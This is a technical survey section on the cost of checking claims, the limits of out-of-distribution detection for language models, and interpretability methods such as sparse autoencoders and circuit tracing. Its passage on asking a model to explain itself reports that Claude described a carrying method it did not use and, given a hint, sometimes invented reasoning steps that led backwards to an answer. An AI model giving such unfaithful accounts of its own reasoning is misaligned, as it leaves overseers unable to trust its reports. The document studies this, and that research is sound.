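Checking claims against evidence costs more. At the earlier price of $20 per million output tokens, a judge model that writes 1,000 tokens about each claim costs 2 cents per claim. The table assumes that human checkers spend three minutes on each claim and earn $40 an hour as generalists or $150 as specialists. Each answer contains 20 claims, and the last column covers the 17,300 answers from the sample-size calculation.

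| Checker | Per claim | Per answer | 17,300 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | $0.02 | $0.40 | $6,920 |
| Generalist | $2.00 | $40 | $692,000 |
| Specialist | $7.50 | $150 | $2.6 million |

The human rates are illustrative, and three minutes would be far too short for a claim about an unfamiliar proof or a rare disease. Even with these assumptions, a person costs about a hundred times as much as the judge model. Automated scoring can take even less computation when a reliable reference text exists. Chen and colleagues found that a small model trained to judge whether a text supports a claim did about as well as gpt-oss-20b, an open language model. They say it needed over 100 times less computation, but their estimates imply a factor of about 29.

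Researchers have language models do much of the labelling. Rubashevskii and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Rehman and Yeh had each model judge its own claims. The guarantee then applies to the judge's verdicts, which may be wrong. Suppose 95% of filtered answers contain only claims that the judge accepts, each answer has five claims, and 2% of accepted claims are false. If those errors are independent, only about 86% of the answers are free of false claims.

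People can audit the judge instead of checking every answer. Confirming that it is right 90% of the time, to within two points, again takes 865 labels, each for a single claim. Doing this in each of 20 subject areas would cost about $35,000 with generalists or $130,000 with specialists, far less than having them label all the answers. The audit measures the judge's errors but does not remove them, and the operator would have to repeat it for new subjects.

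For some tasks, an operator cannot buy labels. An open mathematical problem has no answer key, a forecast gets its label only after the event, and a request for a business plan has many acceptable answers. Yang and colleagues observe that researchers usually test uncertainty methods on tasks with one short right answer, such as trivia, and that how best to apply conformal methods to summaries, conversation and code is still an open question. An operator could calibrate on problems that experts have already solved, but the guarantee would extend to unsolved problems only if they resembled the solved ones, and the hardest unsolved problems probably don't.

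## Why detecting unfamiliar inputs is hard

For a classifier trained to tell ten kinds of animal apart, a photograph of an aeroplane is clearly out-of-distribution (OOD). An OOD detector should flag it, and anyone with the list of classes can check whether it did. There is no such list for a language model trained on much of the internet. Its training text touches on almost every subject, and developers of frontier models rarely let outsiders inspect that text.

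A formal definition does not remove the problem. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, count an input x as OOD if its probability under the training distribution falls below some threshold ε:

p(x) < ε

If unfamiliar inputs were defined as improbable ones, nearly every chatbot prompt longer than a few words would qualify. An ordinary 50-token prompt has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ if the writer has ten equally plausible choices for each token. A useful definition has to identify the differences from the training data that make the model unreliable, which requires already knowing where the model fails.

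It is also unclear which data p should describe. Developers train language models in several phases, and Hofmann and colleagues point out that this makes the training distribution ambiguous. Letters of complaint to a bank might be common in the pretraining text but absent from the tasks used in reinforcement learning.

### Kinds of unfamiliarity

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of shift. In a covariate shift, the input looks different but the right label stays the same, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats receives a cartoon cat. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that was missing from training, so every label the classifier could give is wrong. Requests to a language model can be new in at least four ways, which call for different responses.

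The topic may be new to the model. If an engineer asks about a programming language that her company invented and never published, the model lacks the facts and should abstain or ask for the manual. A new topic is the closest parallel to a semantic shift.

A new style is more like a covariate shift. A farmer might ask a routine question about potato blight in dialect spelling. The right answer is the same as it would be in standard spelling, and he wants it without a warning that his spelling is unusual.

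Some requests look ordinary part by part but combine those parts in a way that no training document does, such as a question about how Norwegian inheritance law treats a share in a Kentucky racehorse. A capable model may still be able to reason its way to an answer, so novelty alone does not determine whether it should try.

Finally, the world may have changed since the training data ended. "Who is the prime minister of Japan?" reads the same before and after a change of government. A detector that examines only the input gives the question the same score both times, so it cannot catch this problem. The operator needs another check, such as having the model look up anything that might have changed.

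Researchers also distinguish near OOD inputs from far ones. For a dog classifier, a wolf is near and a teapot is far. Near inputs are usually harder to detect.

### Using the model's doubt as an alarm

The simplest detector is the maximum softmax probability. The softmax is the formula that turns a network's logits into probabilities, and the detector flags an input when the highest of those probabilities is too low:

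score(x) = maxₖ p(y = k | x)

This takes almost no extra computation, and Li and colleagues report that simple scores like it are still competitive with the best methods on standard tests. But it only measures how much better one known label fits than the others, so it can be high even when none of them fits. Suppose a photograph of an aeroplane shares a few features with cats, and a cat-or-dog classifier gives it a logit of 5 for cat and 1 for dog. The probability of "cat" is then 98%, because the two probabilities have to add up to 100%.

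Detectors also commonly make the opposite error and flag familiar inputs. An ordinary photograph of a cat beside a dog may get 50% for each label, and the detector will flag it. Li and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using pictures to which several labels apply. The uncertainty scores distinguished these from pictures of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

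Researchers often set a detector's threshold so that it accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then report its miss rate, which is the share of unfamiliar inputs it also accepts. At that setting, detectors that used logit-based scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average across 14 image classifiers.

Li and colleagues found still higher miss rates with BART, a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. BART was 96% accurate on familiar sentence pairs, but the detectors missed over 92% of inputs from each of two other collections. One of these, SNLI, has the same task and labels. BART may well have answered many of the SNLI questions correctly, in which case its confidence was justified and the misses did little harm.

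Ensembles and repeated samples share this weakness because they also measure doubt about the answer. They can become less useful as training data grows. With unlimited familiar data, only one model would still fit the data, so epistemic uncertainty would be zero everywhere, including on inputs unlike anything in training. Li and colleagues saw the start of this effect in a small three-class experiment, where a Bayesian detector got worse as they added familiar examples.

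### Distance from the training data

Another approach ignores the model's answer and looks at its features, the activations in the last layer before the output. An engineer runs the training examples through the network, records their features, and calculates the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together. For a new input with features z, she then calculates the Mahalanobis distance:

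d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The formula measures distance relative to normal variation. If familiar inputs typically vary by 10 units in one direction and by 1 unit in another, a 5-unit departure from the average adds 0.25 to d² in the first direction and 25 in the second. For classifiers, engineers usually calculate a separate average for each class and use the distance to the nearest one.

This works only if the features capture what makes the new input different, and training doesn't reward a network for learning features that its task doesn't need. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the distance could identify pictures of dogs as unfamiliar. The task didn't require the network to tell dogs from cats, and the AUROC was 0.54, barely better than guessing.

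Even when the features do contain the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, the detector has no information about which features matter. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images themselves to choose the most revealing combinations of features, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the combinations that worked best for one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so an engineer can't choose them without knowing which unfamiliar inputs the model will receive.

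Features get richer as networks grow, but slowly. The largest network that Li and colleagues tested had been trained on internet-scale image data. A linear classifier trained on its features, using both familiar and unfamiliar images, still fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on the hardest collection. They treat that gap as error that no detector could remove, but a more flexible classifier might close some of it.

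### Why likelihood misleads

A generative model, which learns to produce data like its training data, can also estimate how likely an input is. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that using these estimates to flag unfamiliar inputs can fail completely. They trained a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more likely image.

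| Training data | Familiar test images | Foreign test images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

Both times, the model rated the unfamiliar images as more likely. Over the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits, or a factor of 2³³⁰⁰ in likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern in three families of generative model. However, a model trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 images as more likely.

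A biased coin shows how this can happen. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 1,000 times. The single most likely sequence is 1,000 heads, which is about 10⁷⁰ times as likely as any particular sequence with 600 heads. Yet anyone who saw 1,000 heads would suspect a different coin, because nearly all sequences this coin produces have around 600. Similarly, an image with little variation can be near the centre of the training data and get a very high likelihood without resembling a typical training image. Nalisnick and colleagues traced part of their result to such differences in variance.

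One fix is a typicality test, which flags inputs whose likelihood is too high as well as those whose likelihood is too low. It would flag the 1,000 heads. But Li and colleagues note that different definitions of "typical" can give very different results, and that the choice among them can be arbitrary.

Likelihood also leaves out half of what the operator needs to know. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is unfamiliar are

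P(OOD | x) / P(familiar | x) = [p(x | OOD) / p(x | familiar)] × [P(OOD) / P(familiar)]

A model of the familiar data supplies only the denominator of the first ratio. Li and colleagues give an example in which the input is a single number. Familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0, unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. Under a perfect model of the familiar data, −2 and 2 are equally unlikely. But if both sources are equally common, a value of 2 is 7.4 times as likely to come from the unfamiliar source as from the familiar one, while −2 is about 400 times as likely to come from the familiar one. Moving the model's centre far to the left would improve detection, even though the model would then describe the familiar data very badly.

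Likelihood-ratio methods compare the likelihoods that two models assign to the same text. A hospital that has fine-tuned a language model on clinical notes could compare its likelihood for each request with that of the original base model, and flag text whose likelihood is relatively higher under the base model. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) objects that this takes too much computation and assumes that the base model covers every possible anomaly. The method is also harder to apply to the base model itself, because a developer that has already trained on most of the text it could obtain has no broader model for comparison.

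### Training on sample outliers

If familiar data can't show what unfamiliar inputs look like, a developer can collect some examples. In outlier exposure, she trains the network on two goals at once:

loss = (log score on familiar examples) + α × (log score on outliers, with all labels equally likely)

The second term trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the labels when it receives an outlier, and α sets the term's weight. Li and colleagues tried this on a network trained on CIFAR-10. It improved detection of new classes on most tests, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also made the network less accurate on familiar images and reduced its accuracy on covariate shifts, which are strange but harmless inputs, by over 10%.

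A developer can instead add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the added class. It correctly put bottles and cans in that class, because they resemble cups. It did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Some researchers now use a model to generate the outliers. *Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used LLaVA, a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, to name classes outside a given list that might appear. Its detector gives lower scores to images that match one of these classes. On far OOD images, the detector's average miss rate was 1.4%. A simple score based on the largest logit, which uses no outliers, achieved 1.6%, so these tests leave little room to show a benefit.

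Choosing outliers for a frontier language model is hard. Hofmann and colleagues used C4, a huge collection of web pages, as outliers for a model that summarises news, but text like that is in-distribution for a model trained on the web.

### What familiar data alone can teach

Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, who continue a line of work from 2022, ask when a detector can succeed without any examples of what it must detect. Their setting is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the standard theory of when training on a sample leads to good results on new data. The learner receives n labelled familiar examples and no unfamiliar ones. It then faces a mixture of both, and has to label the familiar inputs and flag the others. If a share π of the mixture is unfamiliar, its risk is

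risk = (1 − π) × (error on familiar inputs) + π × (error on unfamiliar inputs)

OOD detection is learnable for a class of problems if a single learning method, given enough examples, can get as close as desired to the lowest achievable risk on every problem in the class. Fang and colleagues find a condition that any learnable class must satisfy, and use it to prove that OOD detection is not learnable in several settings.

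One obstacle is that unfamiliar inputs can overlap with familiar ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose that half of familiar requests are short and half are long, that the detector can observe only length, and that half of all incoming requests are unfamiliar. In one world, every unfamiliar request is short, so the best rule is to flag short requests, which is wrong 25% of the time. In another, every unfamiliar request is long, so the best rule is to flag long requests, with the same error rate. The training data contain only familiar requests and are identical in both worlds, so the learner has no basis for choosing between the rules. If it flags short requests in the second world, it is wrong 75% of the time. Any rule's error rates in the two worlds average 50%, and more training data can't change that.

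Fang and colleagues add that some of the conditions behind their impossibility results may not hold in practice. Detection becomes possible, for instance, if the two kinds of input never overlap and there is a limited number of familiar ones. Suppose familiar requests are spread evenly over N topics and unfamiliar requests always concern other topics. A detector that flags every topic missing from its training data will never miss an unfamiliar request. After n training examples, the share of familiar requests that it wrongly flags is, on average,

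(1 − 1/N)ⁿ

With 1,000 topics and 5,000 examples, this is 0.7%. With a million topics and the same 5,000 examples, it is 99.5%.

So the method always works eventually, but no single number of examples is enough for every N. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) apply this distinction to out-of-distribution detection in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. Uniform learnability requires one sample size that is enough for every problem in the class, while non-uniform learnability lets the sample size depend on the problem. They show that several cases that cannot be learned uniformly can be learned non-uniformly, and they provide a learning method for every case that can be learned.

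Both papers' results are compatible with detectors being useful, and Garov and Chaudhuri say that detection works reasonably well in practice. But the theory means that nobody can certify a detector from familiar data alone. A developer has to assume something about the inputs that will arrive, and a good test result is evidence about inputs like those in the test. Conformal prediction has the same limitation, because its guarantee requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases.

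### Detectors for language models in 2026

Hofmann and colleagues worked on a problem where it was clear which inputs were out of distribution. Their main test used PEGASUS, a language model fine-tuned to summarise BBC articles. Earlier researchers had found that a model of this kind sometimes summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted".

The usual method averages the features of the tokens in a text and then calculates the Mahalanobis distance, but averaging can hide what is unusual. In a toy example, familiar texts have one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts have tokens at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to (0, 0). A new method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with several learned weighted averages, each of which can give more weight to particular tokens. It trains on the features of 100,000 familiar texts and leaves the language model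 unchanged.

The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar inputs each method misses when it wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. The methods had no sample outliers to work with. Deep SVDD, the strongest earlier method, trains a small network to map familiar examples close to a single point.

| Unfamiliar texts | Mahalanobis distance | Deep SVDD | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 92% | 74% | 13% |
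| Articles from 38 news publications | 64% | 36% | 6% |
| Reddit posts | 2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Casual dialogues | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Average | 40% | 28% | 5% |

AP-OOD helped most on the near cases, where the familiar and unfamiliar texts were both news articles. It helped far less with a model that translates English into French. Its average miss rate there was 70%, compared with 77% for perplexity, and its miss rate on one news collection was 94%. Hofmann and colleagues caution that detecting unfamiliar text in particular collections may not mean a method can do so in general, since most possible inputs remain untested.

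Ganguly and colleagues' method, Trust The Typical (T3), uses OOD detection to block harmful prompts. Most safety filters learn from examples of harmful text, but T3 learns only from about 40,000 safe prompts. Three small models convert each new prompt into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning. T3 then checks where the prompt lies relative to its nearest neighbours among the safe prompts, and flags it if the pattern is unusual.

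Ganguly and colleagues mainly report the share of safe prompts that a filter flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of harmful ones. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, this was 2% for T3 and 52% for Perspective API, the best of the existing filters. That is about a 26-fold improvement; the 37-fold improvement they claim is relative to a weaker filter. On a collection of online comments, Perspective API did slightly better than T3, at 14% compared with 17%.

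These results may reflect where the texts came from more than whether they were harmful. The harmful examples come from each benchmark, and the safe ones come from collections of instructions for chatbots, so a detector could separate them just by telling tweets from instructions. T3 did much worse on XSTest, whose harmful prompts are short, plainly worded questions. To catch 95% of them, it had to flag at least 81% of safe prompts. Its steady performance across more than 14 languages is open to the same doubt. T3 was trained on English, and if the safe prompts in the test were also English, it could have scored well just by flagging text in other languages.

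In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) use OOD methods to find wrong answers rather than unfamiliar inputs. They treat the model's choice of each token as a classification in which every token in the vocabulary is a class. They compare a hallucination to the output of a classifier that is shown an animal it never trained on and still has to name one it knows.

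One of their two scores measures how close the model came to choosing a different token. If w₁ and w₂ are the weight vectors that the output layer uses for the chosen token and an alternative, the distance from the features to the point where the choice would flip is approximately

distance = (logit₁ − logit₂) / ‖w₁ − w₂‖

If the chosen token's logit is 3 higher than an alternative's and their weight vectors are 1.5 apart, the distance is 2. The detector averages this distance over the most likely alternatives and adjusts for how far the features lie from the average of the training data. It then averages the results over the whole answer, and a low value suggests an error.

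The adjustment needs an average over the training data, which outsiders can't compute because the data are huge and often secret. Liu and colleagues instead use the point at which the output layer favours no token over any other, which they calculate from the model's weights. For their other score, this substitute worked better than an average taken from a sample of questions.

The table gives the AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones.

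| Model and questions | Perplexity | Semantic entropy, three samples | Distance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, common sense | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, school mathematics | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, algebra | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, common sense | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, school mathematics | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, algebra | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

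The distance score adds about 2% to the time per token and needs no training or extra samples. Its lead over the best alternative is sometimes small. On school mathematics, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.74 for Llama and 0.76 for Qwen, although it needs extra samples. Liu and colleagues say the lead can also shrink on trivia, where answers are only a few tokens long.

None of the three papers reports results on a frontier model. The language models that Hofmann and colleagues tested and T3's embedding models each have fewer than a billion parameters. T3 could run in front of a model of any size, but it compares prompts with its own collection of safe text and does not show what the larger model was trained on. Liu and colleagues tested the largest model in the three papers, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, in additional experiments. Hofmann and colleagues list three obstacles to applying their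 method to large language models: the training data is secret, text that is truly outside such broad data is hard to find, and several phases of training create ambiguity.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 10,000 of a million requests are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 990,000. It flags 9,500 unfamiliar requests and 49,500 familiar ones, so only about 16% of its flags are correct.

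The detector in this example performs about as well as AP-OOD did in its best result. The table applies other results to the same million requests.

| Detector | Unfamiliar requests caught | Familiar requests flagged | Total flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-OOD, summarising | 95% | 5% | 59,000 | 16% |
| AP-OOD, translating | 30% | 5% | 52,500 | 6% |
| Hypothetical | 95% | 1% | 19,400 | 49% |
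| Hypothetical | 95% | 0.1% | 10,500 | 91% |

Reducing false alarms therefore helps much more than catching the last few unfamiliar requests. If a detector caught all 10,000 unfamiliar requests but also flagged 5% of the rest, only 17% of its flags would be correct. The share of unfamiliar requests matters just as much. If it were 10% instead of 1%, about 68% of the original detector's flags would be correct. Nobody knows this share for a general chatbot, because measuring it would require the missing definition of an unfamiliar request.

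Whether 59,000 flags are too many depends on how the operator handles them. If a person spends two minutes on each and earns $40 an hour, reviewing them all costs about $79,000. If the model refuses every flagged request, 49,500 people with ordinary questions get no answer. But if a flag only triggers a web search, the operator may be able to tolerate five false alarms for every correct one.

### Does broad training make detection unnecessary?

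Arguably, frontier developers have already found a better solution, which is to train on so much data that little remains unfamiliar. Some evidence supports this. Li and colleagues find that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection, and they argue that people often want a model to cope with mild shifts rather than flag them. For example, a model that understands dialect spelling doesn't need to flag it. Developers can also adapt a model to new material. Yang and colleagues cover several methods, including retrieving documents while the model answers and editing particular facts in the model.

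The usual reply is that unfamiliarity and error are different, as DeepSeek-V3's invented birthdays illustrate. Broad training makes unfamiliar questions rarer, but models still get ordinary ones wrong. Liu and colleagues tested their detectors on standard common-sense and mathematics questions and found many wrong answers to detect.

That reply also weakens the case for OOD detection, because an operator who cares about errors could look for them directly and ignore whether an input is unfamiliar. But engineers test error detectors on familiar questions, so the operator still needs to know when a request is unlike the test questions.

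Broad training has probably made detection unnecessary for most changes of style. It also helps with new combinations of familiar elements, to the extent that the model can reason about them. It can't supply a company's unpublished manuals or last week's election result, and for those a search or a date check is more promising than a general detector. Detection is easier for an operator with a narrow purpose than for the developer of a general model. A bank that wants its assistant to discuss only mortgages can collect examples of mortgage questions and flag everything else, which gives it a fairly clear boundary, similar to that of the ten-animal classifier.

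## What it takes to explain a frontier model's answer

A low confidence score or an out-of-distribution (OOD) flag warns a user that an answer may be wrong, but doesn't explain why. An explanation can be a score for how much each part of the input contributed to the output, the model's own account of how it reached its answer, or a trace of the internal computation, which is the goal of interpretability research. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually caused the output, and each of the three kinds needs a different test of faithfulness.

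### Scoring the input

An engineer can measure how much a word contributed by deleting it and seeing how the output changes, but the result depends on which other words are present. Suppose a model estimates the chance that a film review is positive. It gives 50% for a blank review, 30% for "not", 10% for "bad" and 70% for "not bad". Adding "bad" to a blank review lowers the estimate by 40 points, while adding it to "not" raises the estimate by 40 points.

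Shapley values, a method from game theory, average a word's effect over every order in which someone could add the words:

score of a word = average over all orders of (output with the word − output just before adding it)

Here "not" changes the estimate by −20 points if it comes first and +60 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 20. The score for "bad" is the average of −40 and +40, or zero. The scores correctly add up to the 20-point difference between the full phrase and a blank review. But a reader would conclude that "bad" made no difference, even though deleting it from "not bad" lowers the estimate from 70% to 30%. Deleting words is also the natural test of faithfulness, because the output should change when words with high scores are removed but not when words with scores near zero are.

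Shapley values score how much each token in a prompt contributed to the model's answer. Calculating them exactly for a 50-token prompt requires running the model on every subset of the tokens, which takes about 10¹⁵ runs. Estimating them by adding the tokens in 100 random orders takes about 5,000. Most of the shortened prompts are unlike anything people write, so the model's behaviour on them may be unreliable. Even accurate scores don't show how the model used the tokens to produce its answer.

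### Asking the model

Asking the model to explain its own answer takes the least computation. At the earlier price of $20 per million output tokens, a 300-token explanation costs 0.6 cents, but it may be false. When researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the standard school method of carrying the 1. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the network used two parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

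A model's written reasoning can also misrepresent how it reached an answer. Researchers found internal activity that matched the steps Claude wrote down for the square root of 0.64, but no sign of the calculation it described for the cosine of a large number. When they supplied a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and invented intermediate steps that led to it.

Evaluators can also use hints to test a model's account of its answer without access to the network, by asking a question with and without a wrong hint. If the hint changes the answer and the account doesn't mention the hint, the account has left out a cause. A model that passes may still leave out other causes, because each test covers only one influence.

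### Finding units a person can read

To trace a model's computation, researchers first need to break it into parts that people can understand. Single neurons are poor candidates because many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that tries to separate these concepts. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained hundreds of them on Gemma 2, Google's family of open models. The procedure has three steps:

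1. Run the language model on billions of tokens of text and record its activations at one location. Each token produces a list of n numbers, x.
2. Train the autoencoder to rebuild x from a "dictionary" of M directions, where M is much larger than n, using only a few directions at a time.
3. Collect texts that activate a given direction strongly, and have a person or a language model describe what they have in common. The directions are called features, and a feature might respond to legal language or to the state of Texas.

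In the second step, the autoencoder calculates a strength f for every feature and then a reconstruction x̂:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Training sets the weights W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂. The function σ sets a feature's strength to zero if it falls below a learned threshold. The training loss is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features. If λ is 0.01, a description with three features and an error of 0.05 has a loss of 0.08. One with ten features and an error of 0.01 has a loss of 0.11, so training favours the simpler description.

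Training a single autoencoder takes little computation. Based on the reported speed, one with 131,000 features takes about a day on eight of Google's older AI processors. But Lieberum and colleagues wanted to cover three locations in every layer of two models, along with parts of a third, so their main release contains more than 400 autoencoders. Together these have over 30 million features, many of which are probably duplicates.

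The whole project used over 20% of the computation that trained GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model. Google DeepMind (2024) also put it at about 15% of the computation that trained Gemma 2 9B. At 15%, a similar project for a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $15 million, though nobody knows whether the share stays constant as models grow.

The project also had to store about 20 pebibytes of activations. That is some 200 times the roughly 100 tebibytes needed for eight billion tokens of activations from one location in the 9-billion-parameter model. Storing activations for 10 to 100 days was still at least ten times cheaper than rerunning the language model once to regenerate them.

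The following year, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes dictionaries that span several layers, since a network can spread one concept across layers as well as neurons. These need far more parameters and computation because features in each layer can contribute to every later one. A 20-layer model has 210 such pairings, counting each layer with itself, and a 60-layer model has 1,830. Specialised code kept the computation roughly proportional to the number of layers, but the number of parameters still grows with the square of the number of layers. Only the two smallest models have dictionaries that span all layers.

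### What the reconstruction loses

Anything the dictionary misses is also missing from the explanation. To measure how much this matters, researchers replace the original activations with the reconstruction while the language model runs, and record how much worse its log score gets. If the score worsened by 0.1, the model would be giving the correct next token about 10% less probability on average.

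In both Gemma projects, the damage was consistently greater in the residual stream, the main channel that carries information from layer to layer, than in the layers' separate contributions to it. Lieberum and colleagues suggest this is because an error there affects everything downstream. Of the text collections they tested, the autoencoders did worst on multilingual records of the European Parliament, probably because the autoencoders had trained mainly on English and these records were out of distribution for them.

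Wider dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but some of the extra features only split an existing concept into narrower ones. Both teams also note that researchers have no agreed way to measure how good an autoencoder is.

Anthropic's researchers measured the loss more directly in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which combined features into circuits, the chains of features that lead to an output. They trained a dictionary to take over part of the computation in an 18-layer model. This readable substitute predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard ones, on which the original was right but less than 80% confident.

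### Tracing a circuit

To explain a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add a correction at every point where the substitute model differs from the original model, so that the final outputs match exactly. These corrections have no interpretation. They then calculate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output, and draw the result as a graph.

The graph that traces how a model reached its answer can have millions of connections, even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections can remain. A researcher then groups related features by hand. The graph also omits part of the mechanism, because it shows what information the network moved between words but not why.

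*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used a dictionary of 30 million features to apply the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". It also showed a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

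A graph like this is only a hypothesis, since the substitute might reach the same answer in a different way. The researchers tested it by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas ones but hardly affected those for naming a capital, as expected from the graph. This is stronger evidence than there usually is for the other two kinds of explanation, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and observed the effect. These experiments don't show that the graph is complete.

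Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A trained researcher could sometimes see the main mechanism within ten minutes and usually understood the overall picture in one to two hours, but validation took additional time. In its summary of the work, Anthropic puts the time at a few hours per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words.

Two hours of a specialist's time cost $300 at the $150 an hour assumed earlier. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, each satisfying explanation of a single output token costs about $1,200. Tracing one token in each of a million answers would cost $300 million in labour, compared with $10,000 to generate the answers. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) let outsiders produce these graphs for popular open models without building the software, but they still have to interpret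 the graphs themselves.

### The "can't answer" circuit

One of the circuits is directly relevant to abstention. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it didn't recognise the name and replied that it could find no definitive record of him. Without the chat format, it continued a sentence as a base model would and named pickleball.

In the chat version, the researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks something. "Known answer" features, which respond to familiar people and topics, switch them off. This happened for Michael Jordan, and the model replied "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a sport for him, such as chess.

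The same mechanism can fail without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar. When the researchers strongly suppressed them, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined. The model declined without this intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. It therefore appears to have relied on familiarity with a name instead of knowledge of the answer.

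Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have an interesting effect. The researchers traced only one natural hallucination in detail, in a model that is now two years old, and invented citations may not have the same cause as invented birthdays or wrong sums.

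### Automated labelling

People can't label 30 million features by hand at a reasonable price. At three minutes each and $40 an hour, the work would cost $60 million. Using a language model that writes 1,000 tokens per feature would cost about $600,000.

Researchers have already begun to rely less on human judges. *Gemma Scope* reported both ratings from human judges and tests of model-written explanations. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall and colleagues used only an automated system. It shows a language model some texts that activate a feature and some that don't, and prompts it to explain the feature. The model then uses the explanation to pick out the texts that activate the feature from a shuffled list. The more often it is right, the higher the feature's score.

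*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that the scores fail to separate trained language models from ones with random weights. A random network has learned nothing, so a high score can't by itself show that a feature is a concept the model learned in training. The paper also cites a 2025 finding that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, so labels for one autoencoder's features may not apply to another's.

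Automation has greatly reduced the cost of labelling, but labelling is only part of the work. The hours Anthropic's researchers reported went into reading graphs whose features they could already inspect, and then testing what they found. Anthropic expects that tracing the thousands of words a modern model writes while reasoning will require better methods, and perhaps help from AI in interpreting the results.

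Another option is to read words from the network without building a dictionary. Liang and colleagues describe the calculation, which applies the model's own output layer to activations h from an earlier layer:

word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(ρh))

W contains the output layer's weights, norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and ρ is a fixed adjustment that compensates for reading the activations early. The result is a list of likely words, so nobody has to label anything. Liang and colleagues cite a July 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues, on representations that a model can put into words, as one source for the adjustment. The method takes far less computation than training a dictionary. It shows which words score highest for an internal state, but not how the network arrived at that state or whether later layers use it, so researchers still have to intervene to establish a cause.

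### Training a model to be readable

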